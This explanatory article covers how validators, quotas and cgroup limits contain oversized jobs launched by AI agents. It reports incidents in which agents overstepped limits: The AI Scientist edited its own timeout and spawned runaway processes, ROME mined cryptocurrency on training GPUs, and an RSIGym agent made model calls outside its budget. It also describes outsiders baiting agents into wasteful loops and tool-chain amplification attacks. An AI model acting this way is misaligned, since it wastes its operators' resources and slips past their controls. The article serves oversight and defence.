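# How validation checks and resource limits contain oversized jobs requested by AI agents

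## How can one job exhaust a computer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Researchers and engineers now use agents to write and launch experiments, simulations and software builds. Some of these jobs need more memory, processor time, disk space or money than the machine or project has, and often nobody is watching when they start. Validation checks examine a job before it runs, and resource limits cap what it can use while it runs. Both are older than AI agents, because people sharing a computer have always sometimes requested more than it could provide.

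### From a tool call to a job

The language model relies on other software to start programs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process as a loop. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools.

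Some tools only read files, while others give an agent access to the shell, the command line from which a user can start almost any program. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists a shell tool and tools that run commands in the background, start more agents and schedule prompts for later.

The host is the computer, or shared cluster of computers, on which the agent's commands run. The model usually runs elsewhere. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement on the University of Southern California's clusters, where the agent's command-line program runs under the researcher's own account while the model runs in the provider's cloud. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, points out that an agent there has the same permissions as its user. The agent can therefore launch any job that the user could launch by mistake.

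A shell call makes the agent software start a new process on the host, and that process does the heavy work. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 software-repair tasks on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, with no resource limits set. The agent software used a steady amount of memory, about 185 MB. Test suites and package installations raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and sometimes to 4 GB, before it dropped back.

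Each of those tasks ran in a container, which Nextflow's *Hello Containers* defines as a standalone unit of software holding everything an application needs to run, including code, system libraries and settings. A container separates a program from other programs' files and settings, but it shares the host's processors and memory with everything else running there. There is no limit on how much of either it can request unless someone sets one.

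A job is a program started to do one piece of work, often unattended. It can keep running after the tool call that started it has returned. In Clawdbot, an open-source agent since renamed OpenClaw, a shell command still running after ten seconds moves to the background by default. The tool call returns the status "running", and the model can start something else. The command can continue for 1,800 seconds before the default timeout kills it.

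On a cluster, users log in to a login node, a shared machine for editing and small tests, and send heavy work to the compute nodes through a scheduler, which is software that queues jobs and assigns each to machines with room for it. Slurm is a common scheduler. According to SchedMD's manual page, its submission command, *sbatch*, exits as soon as Slurm's controller has the script, though the job may then wait a long time for its resources. The script opens with lines that list the resources the job needs. NERSC's example of a script that an agent might draft requests one node, four graphics processors (GPUs) and ten minutes, and names the account to charge. An agent can also submit such a script, and for long tasks the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* suggests running the agent itself inside a batch job.

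### What can run out

How far a failure spreads depends mostly on whether the job shares the exhausted resource with other programs. Running out of GPU memory on a card reserved for one job affects only that job. But all programs on the host share its processors, main memory, disk and process IDs, so without a limit one job can take these from all the others.

Processor contention slows a computer without crashing it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides processor time among running programs, so everything takes longer when a job has far more busy threads than the host has cores. This is a nuisance on a private workstation, but USC CARC warns that one job in the wrong place can slow a login node for hundreds of users.

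Memory fails more abruptly, and only when programs start to fill what they were granted. Linux grants programs more memory than the machine has, on the assumption that most will never use all of it. Linux Handbook gives the example of eight applications that together obtain 5 GB on a 4 GB server. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*, once free memory falls below a first threshold, a background process starts to free pages (small blocks of memory), discarding data that also exists on disk and moving other data there. Below a second threshold, any program that asks for memory has to wait until the kernel has freed enough, and the machine may appear frozen to its user. If the kernel still cannot free enough, it invokes the out-of-memory killer, which selects a process and ends it (an out-of-memory kill).

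When memory runs out, the Linux kernel may kill a process that did not cause the shortage. It ranks candidates mainly by how much memory they use, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score* (2024), and the ranking does not depend on which program asked for memory last. The kernel can therefore kill a database that has held most of the memory for a month because a test suite that started a minute ago used up the rest. Sometimes no single job is at fault. Oxford Nanopore, whose workflows analyse DNA sequencing data, warns that several processes running at once can exceed a machine's memory even though none has exceeded its own requirement.

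The error message can also be misleading. In 2022, users of Nextflow, a tool for running scientific workflows, began seeing containers on Amazon's cloud fail with the error "Cannot allocate memory" while the hosts had plenty free. Engineers traced the failures to a kernel bug. File data was piling up faster than the kernel could write it to disk. Until they found a workaround, a host could run only two or three containers at a time.

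A job can exhaust a disk by filling it or by keeping it too busy. When a shared disk is full, every program that writes to it starts to fail, including those that keep system logs. Agents can fill a disk without producing much output. Container images alone came to 456 GB for 111 of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues ran. A busy disk is more of a problem on clusters, where thousands of people may use the same file system. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* lists aggressive reading and writing among the habits that are fine on a laptop but cause instability for other users of its cluster.

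A job can also exhaust a less obvious resource, the machine's supply of process IDs. Every process needs one, and Kubernetes' *Process ID Limits And Reservations* notes that a machine can easily run out of them while it has plenty of everything else. The host's own background services may then be unable to run. Huawei Cloud's *Changing Process ID Limits (kernel.pid_max)* gives the default limit as 32,768 on its older machines and 4,194,304 on newer ones. A script that keeps launching copies of itself can quickly use up the smaller supply, and an administrator may then be unable to log in and stop it, because logging in requires a new process.

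A GPU has a fixed amount of its own memory. A program that requests more than is free gets an error and usually exits, but the host keeps running. Other programs sharing the GPU may also fail. Slurm jobs request a number of GPUs, so a request for one GPU doesn't show whether the work will fit in its memory.

Wall-clock time, the real time that passes while a job runs, matters because a job holds its allocated resources until it ends. When a Slurm job reaches its time limit, the scheduler signals it to stop and then kills it, and any unsaved work is lost. A job that hangs in its first minute while holding four GPUs keeps them idle until the limit, while other people wait in the queue. If a job requests more time than its section of the cluster permits, Slurm may leave it waiting indefinitely without reporting an error. Large numbers of small jobs also cause trouble, and Aalto Scientific Computing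 warns of agents that submit tens of thousands of them or constantly query the queue to check their progress.

On a metered cloud, which charges for what a customer uses, a job can exhaust the customer's budget while every machine keeps working. The provider continues to supply capacity, so the first sign of trouble may be the bill. University clusters similarly give each project an allocation, or share of computing time, and NERSC warns that incorrect commands may waste it. Such waste harms the project's later work, perhaps weeks after the job finished.

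### Request, use, limit and budget

Four quantities are easy to run together when people talk about how big a job is:

- The request is what a job or its description asks for.
- Use is what the job actually takes while it runs.
- A limit is a ceiling that the operating system or scheduler enforces on the running job.
- A budget is a ceiling on total use across many jobs, such as a project's GPU-hours. What counts against it is the amount already spent.

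Part of the confusion comes from software that treats similar-looking numbers differently. In a Slurm script, the time figure is both a request and a limit, but Slurm does not strictly enforce the memory figure unless administrators have configured it to. Zero is also easy to misread, because a memory request of zero gives the job all the memory on each node, and a time limit of zero requests unlimited time.

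Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, treats resource requests and limits separately. According to its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the scheduler places containers based on their requests and ignores any memory they use beyond that. Suppose a host has 8 GiB of memory and each container requests 256 MiB with no limit. Thirty containers request 7.5 GiB in total, so the scheduler can place them all on the host.

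Suppose each of the thirty containers has the memory profile of the most extreme task that Zheng and colleagues measured, which idled at about 230 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. When all thirty are idle, they use 6,900 MB, which fits in the host's memory. When one starts its heavy step, total use climbs toward 29 × 230 + 4,060 = 10,730 MB, over 2,000 MB more than the host has. The scheduler accepted that container because it requested only 256 MiB, about a fifteenth of what it later tried to use.

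If each container had a memory limit of 512 MiB, the kernel would stop a process inside the container that exceeded it, and the other twenty-nine would continue. The burst would barely count against a budget, since bursts like this one last a second or two.

Jobs that each stay within every limit can also use up a budget together. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent on a researcher's laptop run jobs on Slurm clusters, and proposes a request format that lists resources and budget separately. Its example asks for one GPU for two hours under a budget of eight GPU-hours, which four full-length runs would use up. A fifth request would be identical to the first, so only a running total across jobs would give grounds for refusing it. The ASCEND software checks each request against a threshold but does not yet keep that total.

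### Three points of defence

An oversized job can be stopped at three points. Two of them depend on a design, which is a written description, made before the job runs, of what to run, how many times and on what resources. A validator is ordinary code that checks a design against fixed rules and returns a verdict with a reason. A job that needs 64 GB will not fit on a 32 GB host whether a person or a model wrote the design, which is the basic reason to put both through the same validator. USC CARC similarly describes its rules for agents as good practice on a shared system with or without an agent.

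In the acceptance check, a validator examines a proposed design before the system saves or queues it. The validator uses the text of the design and facts that rarely change, such as the size of the host and the rules of the site. That is enough to multiply 500 runs by two GPU-hours each and reject the 1,000 GPU-hour request. Rejecting a design at this stage wastes little work, because nothing has started and the agent can revise the numbers. The validator cannot be used to predict how busy the host will be when the job's turn comes. Checking the request also does not control what the program does once it runs, and Liu and colleagues caution against treating such checks as containment of the submitted program.

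The pre-execution check repeats the same validation immediately before launch, which may be hours or days later. The validator can now compare the design with the memory and disk space free at that moment and with the remaining budget, but it still has to assume that the design's figures are correct.

A runtime limit works from measured use, so it can catch a job whose design was wrong. On Linux, the usual mechanism is the control group, or cgroup, through which the kernel measures and caps what a set of processes consumes. However, the limit can take effect late. Kubernetes describes its memory limits as reactive, meaning that a container can exceed its limit for a while before the kernel kills anything. The kill may then destroy work the job has already done. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the agent is running in the same container, the model's accumulated context is lost too.

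## When have agents exhausted machines or budgets?

Few of these defences were in place for the first well-documented incidents, which happened in 2024 during work on The AI Scientist. Researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia built this system to do machine-learning research from start to finish. Given a small body of code, it proposed an idea, edited the experiment script, ran it and wrote up the results as a paper. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), each paper cost about $15, mostly for calls to language models. The experiments for hundreds of papers ran largely on one eight-GPU machine over a week. The team had kept the experiments light to save money, but several still used more resources than intended.

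### Runaway experiments at Sakana AI

In one run, the system added a line to the experiment script that launched the same script again. Each copy started another, and the Python processes multiplied until someone had to stop them by hand. According to the model's note, the edit was meant to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reproduces the edit and reports that the script eventually crashed.

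In another run, the system filled a disk by changing the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, at every update. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. Researchers usually save them at intervals in case the job fails. Even a small model can produce this much data, since a 10 MB checkpoint saved at each of 100,000 updates comes to a terabyte. The edit may be only a line or two long, and the script need not contain any large numbers.

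Each experiment also had a two-hour time limit. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to change the code to allow more time instead of making the experiments faster. In the example that Dharna and colleagues show, it raised the limit to four hours.

The developers acknowledged in the 2024 paper that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated the agent's code from the rest of the machine. In their 2026 account, they say the code ran in a "controlled sandbox". The earlier description is probably more accurate, since they wrote it closer to the events and while explaining what had gone wrong. They recommended running the system in a container, limiting its storage and cutting off its internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints, but a container would have stopped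 the relaunching script only if the number of processes was also limited.

The developers also reported a benefit of letting the agent rewrite the script. They had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates, and the agent caught and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. The same freedom also allowed it to add the checkpoints.

### Did the agent break a rule?

The developers described the edited time limits as a way to bypass constraints they had imposed, and saw possible implications for AI safety. A commenter who had read through the released code disagreed in an online discussion of the paper.

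The objection depends on the difference between the experiment script, which the agent was instructed to edit, and the harness, which runs the script and collects its results. The commenter argued, based on the screenshot Sakana published, that the edited timeout was in the experiment script, next to the code that trained the model. None of the released prompts mentioned the timeout or told the agent to leave it alone. If the commenter is right, the agent changed one setting among many in a file it had permission to change.

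The commenter explained the relaunching script in a similar way. The prompt said that "we will run" a certain command after each change. Here "we" meant the harness, but a model could easily read the sentence as an instruction to put the command in the script. Another commenter compared the agent to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to get a failing test to pass, but added that the outcome is a problem whatever the reason.

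The public evidence can't settle the matter. The screenshots don't match anything in the released logs, and the one showing the timeout seems to come from an earlier version of the code, which may have included a warning that nobody outside the team has seen. In their account to Dharna and colleagues, the developers still call the edits "sneaky" and do not address the objection.

Under either reading, the time limit has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it. In the commenter's account, the experiment had no enforced limit, only a number in an editable file; in the developers', it had a limit that the agent could change. In the released code, the commenter found the limit in the harness, where the agent could not edit it.

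Other teams building autonomous research systems have since set limits in advance. The system in *CodeScientist* (2025) made 250 experiment attempts, each limited to $10, 25 rounds of debugging and 90 minutes of running time per round. The whole set could therefore cost at most $2,500, although the time limits would still let one attempt run for 37.5 hours. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes looser limits for a system that runs studies with human participants. The coding agent picks its own timeout, up to a fixed maximum, and storage has a hard limit.

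### The DN42 bill

In May 2026 an agent ran up a cloud bill of $6,531.30 while preparing to scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. They link their machines through private connections and exchange routing information much as internet providers do. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the members' side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

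On 9 May the agent opened a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. It explained that its user wanted it to join the network and index it. The user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. Its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. The members closed the request and pointed the agent to the registration guide.

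Building an index required port scanning, which means sending probes to many addresses to see which services respond. DN42 members do this fairly often, and few object. They normally announce a scan first, let others opt out and keep the probe rate reasonable.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. It chose five large virtual machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 gigabit-per-second network connection, plus load balancers and other services. The stated aim was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Together, the five machines can carry 112.5 gigabits per second, more than five times that rate. The agent then repeatedly reapplied its template, a file that lists the cloud resources to create, and each time AWS built another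 copy of the whole setup.

Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work. So much hardware was pointless because the address space is too large to scan in full. Lan Tian's post includes a calculation for scanning fd00::/8, a block of internet addresses in which the first 8 of 128 bits are fixed. The other 120 bits allow about 1.3 × 10³⁶ addresses. At 20 gigabits per second, with probes of around 100 bytes, a scanner sends 25 million probes a second and would need more than 10²¹ years to try them all. A useful scan has to start with the addresses in use, and a hobby network has few enough of those for a small server to handle.

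The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and learned the cost from the charge to their card. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. According to InfoQ, no warning came sooner because AWS's billing data can lag by up to a day, and its budget alerts use the same data. AWS's activity log records the launch of a new machine within minutes, so an alert on launches of large machines would have reached the operator before most of the money was spent.

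Members may have caused some of the cost. Lan Tian's headings include "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggest that members baited the agent after working out what it was. InfoQ's account of the bill mentions only the infrastructure the agent chose. The members later banned the agent and restricted participation to real people. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed."

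InfoQ reports this story alongside a $14,000 charge that a three-person agency received for a single day. Attackers had stolen the agency's AWS keys and used them to run language models, so the charge did not come from an agent the agency was running.

Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, has seen large companies pause promising agent projects because they were not confident about the cost. One task can trigger hundreds of requests to a model, so a trial with a few employees does not reliably predict the bill for thousands. AWS now offers a gateway that enforces a dollar budget before each request reaches a model.

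### Agents that strangers can talk to

The DN42 members may have made an agent waste money as a joke. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders could do that. They set up agents on OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and gave each one a virtual machine with a 20 GB disk and unrestricted shell access. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, but in the tests that follow, the requests came from someone else.

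The idea for the first test came from a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop, and made four attempts:

- They asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It found one recent change, waited about three minutes and stopped, as it should have.
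- They asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and watch that same file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, neither with any condition for stopping, and announced that the setup was complete.
- They had Ash compare notes with a second agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code, but the exchange ended by itself after about six minutes.
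- They told both agents to answer every message from the other with a thought and a follow-up question. The conversation went on for at least nine days.

The nine-day conversation did little harm because it used only about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for. The second attempt is more worrying because watching a file is such an ordinary request. When someone asked Ash what would happen with ten files instead of one, it correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that would scale better.

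In a separate test, a researcher asked two other agents to remember their conversations with her, and each started a file about her that grew with every exchange. She also sent more than ten emails in a row with attachments of about 10 MB, until the owner confirmed that the email server could no longer handle the load. Ten such attachments total about 100 MB, or half a percent of one agent's disk, so the mail service reached its limit long before the host ran short of space. The agents had not told their owner that data was accumulating.

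### Training hardware and research budgets

AI developers have also caught agents using laboratory resources for unassigned work. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, a model from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Early one morning during training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining.

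The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside break-in, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had been using GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although no task called for it. This took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs, but the team gave no figure for either in its account.

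The researchers created new training examples meant to teach the model safer behaviour and tightened its restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Axios got no immediate comment from the team or Alibaba.

*RSIGym* (2026) describes a much smaller case, in an environment where agents carry out AI research on a fixed budget. In one run, Anthropic's model Opus 5 sent 15 successful requests to other models that did not count against the budget. They used about 102,000 tokens, more than Ash and Flux used in nine days, and would have cost $0.06 at list prices. A separate agent that monitors every run and its spending in real time reported the requests. The researchers stopped the run before the agent had submitted any work and left it out of their results. In both laboratories, the agents had worked around restrictions on what they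 could access or spend.

Six cents is a negligible amount, but the same accounting gap would have let a larger sum through. The sum stayed small because a monitor alerted someone during the run. The DN42 operator had no such monitor and found out from a card charge.

### Accident, poor judgement or manipulation

The relaunching script and the terabyte of checkpoints look like accidents. In both cases, the code did far more than the experiment needed, and nothing suggests that the model's plan included the excess.

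The DN42 bill came mainly from poor judgement. The agent meant to rent those five machines, but they were far too large for the job. The duplicate copies are closer to an accident, and any baiting by the members would count as manipulation. On the commenter's reading, the edited time limits also reflect poor judgement, because the agent asked for more time when a faster experiment would have solved the problem.

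Outside manipulation explains the nine-day conversation and the overloaded mail server. It explains less about Ash's two endless scripts, because an owner could have made the same request in good faith with the same result.

ROME's mining and the uncounted requests in *RSIGym* don't fit any of these labels well. In both cases, the agent used resources that nobody had given it for that purpose. Neither agent had misjudged the size of a legitimate job, and neither report describes an outsider prompting the agent to do it. A check on the size of proposed jobs would not have helped, because nobody proposed these jobs.

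A disk quota stops a job from saving a terabyte of checkpoints, whatever the cause. A check made before the job runs works only if the request shows how large the job will be. The DN42 agent's template listed machines by type and number, so a validator could have rejected it before AWS built anything. The AI Scientist's edits changed ordinary code without stating a size, so a validator would have had no figure to compare with a limit.

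The public record of these incidents is thin. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers mostly share such stories informally and seldom write them up. The DN42 case became public because the agent asked strangers for help and one of them keeps a blog. Companies have little reason to announce that an agent filled a disk overnight. The published accounts also lack totals. *The AI Scientist* mentions "one run", "another run" and "some cases" from a project that produced hundreds of papers, but doesn't report how many runs had an experiment that got out of hand.

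## Why is an agent's demand hard to predict?

A validator compares the figures in a design with fixed limits. Some figures are exact, such as the number of runs, the number of GPUs or the type of machine. But whoever writes the design has to guess how much memory a new program needs and how long it takes, because nobody knows until it has run. If the guess is too low, the validator accepts a job that will not fit. If it is too high, the validator may refuse a job that would have fitted (a false denial), or the scheduler may reserve capacity that the job never uses.

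### How much the demand varies

The most detailed measurements of agents' resource use come from Zheng and colleagues, who recorded processor and memory use every second during 144 software-repair runs. Claude Code attempted 111 tasks using GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a local GPU, and 33 of the same tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran in Anthropic's cloud.

On a machine with 24 cores, average processor use was just 13% of a single core with Haiku and 8% with GLM. Memory was the scarce resource because its use had short, steep peaks. The most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. No single figure describes such a job well, because a request for 4,060 MB leaves over 90% of the memory unused on average, while a limit of 264 MB would kill the job at its first heavy step.

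The size of a memory peak depended on which command the agent ran. Git commands, which manage versions of code, added an average of 13.5 MB, while the heaviest 5% of Haiku's test runs added 518 MB or more. Agent runs with more rounds between model and tools tended to last longer, but the number of rounds had almost no correlation with peak memory.

Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks, a 20-fold spread. Demand also varies between runs of the same task, so past runs are not a reliable guide. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent wrote a different solution each time, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, a 1.8-fold difference.

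Three runs of one task can't show how large such differences usually are. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample, though it measures tokens rather than seconds. Eight models attempted 500 software tasks four times each. The highest token count among the four runs was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases the difference reached 30-fold.

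The memory figures come from one machine, one agent program and two fairly small models, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. Stronger models may take on heavier work. Sampling once a second can also miss shorter peaks, and in these runs memory sometimes changed by 2.9 GB from one sample to the next. The general pattern will probably hold more widely, because the peaks come from test suites and package installers, which need the same memory whichever model starts them.

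### People guess badly too

Users of shared clusters have had to make similar forecasts for decades. When the next job in the queue needs more resources than are free, the scheduler reserves a start time for it and runs smaller jobs first if they will finish before then. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) explains that this practice, called backfilling, is why most schedulers require a run time with every job. Accuracy is usually measured by dividing the actual run time by the requested one. *Job Scheduling in High Performance Computing* (2021) reports that the average is below 60% on many working systems.

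Recent figures are worse. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) covers a year of records from France's national computing centre for particle physics, with 44.7 million jobs from 945 users. The median completed job used only about 10% of the time its user had requested. Giving longer jobs more weight raised the median above 20%, which suggests that people think harder about requests that matter. On the main part of the cluster, the scheduler had allocated 95% of the memory, but jobs used only 50%.

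Users have good reason to request more than they need. The cluster kills a job that reaches its time or memory limit, while requesting too much time has little downside for the user beyond perhaps a longer wait. Even with this padding, 1.22% of jobs ran out of time and 0.4% ran out of memory. That comes to about 725,000 jobs a year, or 2,000 a day.

### How well models forecast their own work

Language models have less information to predict from than these users do. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that training may give a model information about how long a task takes a person, but no direct information about the model's own speed, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider is. The model also can't predict how long its tools will take or how often it will have to retry. On 68 short tasks, the median forecast was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6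 times too long for GPT-4o, while two small open models tended to underestimate. On six longer tasks with tools, forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

Newer models make better forecasts. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes.

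| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6-fold | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9-fold | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8-fold | 6 minutes |

With a 2.6-fold error, a task forecast to take an hour might take about 23 minutes or about 2.6 hours. Each agent ran each task only once, so part of the error reflects ordinary variation between runs, which no forecaster could remove.

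Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code before it estimated how many tokens a repair would take. All eight models underestimated, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was never above 0.39, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. For two of the older models, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the repair. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models to estimate the remaining cost at each step of a task. In four test environments, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated.

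One likely reason is that each call to the model includes the conversation so far, so any text a step adds is processed again in every later call. According to *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), if one part of a run adds *g* tokens to the conversation and *n* calls follow, those calls use an extra *n* × *g* tokens. A test log of 10,000 tokens followed by 40 calls therefore adds 400,000 tokens to the total. Forecasting that total requires predicting both how much each step will add and how many steps will follow.

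The time and tokens an agent uses are also separate from the resources needed by a job it launches. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts for such jobs by giving models a description of a deep-learning job and asking how long it would run. On 16 text-generation jobs, forecasts from two open-weight models were 90 to 99% too low on average when the models were given no examples. With errors of that size, a 100-second job would be forecast to take 1 to 10 seconds.

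No single safety margin corrects all these errors. Doubling every forecast would make most of the time estimates in *AgentTime* worse and would still leave the forecasts for text-generation jobs 5 to 50 times too low. None of these studies tested whether a model can forecast memory use, although a memory shortage harms other programs on a host more abruptly than a shortage of any other resource.

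### Why the requests grow

Bad forecasts can make a request differ from what the job needs, but the job itself may also be larger than necessary, often because the agent's instructions give it no reason to limit computing. If the goal is to find the best result, a design with 500 runs looks at least as good as one with 50. People on a shared cluster have some reason to limit their use. At the French centre, for example, heavy use lowers a group's priority for later jobs. Those later delays don't affect an agent whose session ends with the task.

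The extra resources often do little to improve results. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was usually highest in runs of intermediate cost, and that the most expensive runs kept opening and editing the same files. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work about 16 times longer, scores rose on only about a quarter of the tasks.

The number of runs in an experiment also multiplies with each setting the agent varies. Suppose an agent wants to test every combination of five learning rates, four batch sizes and five model sizes, with five random seeds each. That is 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 500 runs, or 1,000 GPU-hours if each run takes two. Adding another setting with three values makes the design only a line longer but raises the total to 3,000 GPU-hours. An error in the estimated time per run is multiplied too. If each run really takes five GPU-hours, the original grid needs 2,500,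 and the errors don't cancel out because every run is underestimated by the same amount.

When a step fails, an agent may retry it, which adds unplanned work. Zheng and colleagues defined a retry loop as three or more consecutive uses of the same test command. They found such loops in 85% of Haiku's runs and 97% of GLM's, with as many as 56 repeats. Much of this repetition is useful, since rerunning a test after a change shows whether the change worked. But it took up a fifth of GLM's execution time, and some attempts left memory unreleased, up to 502 MB. A memory limit that is high enough for the first attempt may therefore be too low for a later one.

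Agents are also slow to give up. In runs that eventually failed, the models that Lin and colleagues tested still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens per task.

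Finally, someone may cause the waste on purpose. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, published by the software security community OWASP, defines the general problem as an application letting users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a language model, which can cause service failures and financial losses. In one form, called "denial of wallet", an attacker sends so many requests to a pay-per-use service that its owner can't afford the bill. An attacker can also write a request so that answering it takes as much computation as possible.

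An attacker can increase an agent's demand without direct access to the agent. Promptfoo's *Stealthy Tool Chain Amplification* describes how the operator of an outside tool can alter the tool's descriptions and error messages so that an agent keeps calling it and writing long replies. Demand often rises without an attacker, too. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that a badly configured automation is enough to run up a large bill.

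Unbounded consumption was tenth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It rose to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*. OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement for the new edition against thousands of real incidents, so the higher rank may reflect more than opinion. The 2025 definition covers only use of the model itself, so a runaway simulation on the host would not strictly count. Several of the recommended remedies, such as quotas, timeouts and caps on queued actions, would still work for both excessive model use and runaway jobs.

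### What an estimate is good for

A rough estimate is enough to catch a job that is far too large. If a project has 100 GPU-hours left, the 1,000-hour grid is too large even if the estimate is several times too high. Estimates also help sort jobs. *TARE* (2026) reports that users' run-time estimates are poor across a whole cluster but especially valuable for the jobs that use the most resources. Scheduling may not require perfect accuracy. When *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* replaced users' requests with actual run times in a simulation, the schedule did not always improve.

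An administrator can also plan around errors that are consistent across many jobs. Because its users ask for too much memory, the French centre tells its scheduler that the machines on its main partition have about 30% more memory than they do. Memory rarely runs out, and when it does, the centre kills the excess jobs and runs them again later. Agents' errors are harder to plan around because agents ask for too much of some resources and too little of others.

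Measurements can help estimate the resource needs of some jobs. *xMem* (2025) describes a way to estimate the peak GPU memory of a training job without using a GPU. The software runs the job on a CPU, records its memory operations, and then simulates how the GPU would handle them. This suits training, which repeats much the same step many times, but it would not help with an agent's session, where later steps depend on results that do not exist yet.

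Much of the information needed to forecast an agent's token use only becomes available once the job is running. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents, before they began a task, for ranges that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time. The ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time. A separate forecaster trained on past runs reached 82.0%, but its ranges were about twice as wide. It reached 91.2% once it could update its forecast after each call to the model. Its central estimates also improved during the run. They were on average slightly worse than those of the best competing method before a task started, but their error was 28% smaller once it was under way.

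Imperfect forecasts made during a run can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically stopping each run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have stopped some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

No forecast can guarantee that a particular job will fit. Even if a 90% range is perfectly calibrated, with misses equally likely on either side, 5% of runs will exceed its upper end, or about 25 in a grid of 500. The upper end is still a sensible limit for each run, but the operating system or scheduler has to enforce it.

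## What can a validator refuse before a design is accepted?

A validator can work from a rough estimate of what one run needs, but it must calculate the design's total needs before comparing them with a cap. If it refuses the design, it must explain why clearly enough for the author to fix it.

### From a design to a verdict

The validator first parses the design, reading its text into named fields such as the settings to try, the GPUs each run needs and the time each run should take. Designs therefore have to follow a fixed format, often JSON, a plain-text notation that software can read. The validator should refuse a design if a field is missing or has a name it doesn't recognise. Lenient software skips unknown names, so a design that misspells "time_limit" could run with no time limit.

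The validator can next check types and ranges. For example, the number of random seeds must be a whole number of at least one, and the number of GPUs per run can't exceed what the largest machine has. Lower bounds matter because zero means "no limit" in some Slurm settings. The validator also needs a rule for units. If the time field accepts a bare "30", the validator may read it as seconds when the author meant minutes, making the computed total 60 times too low.

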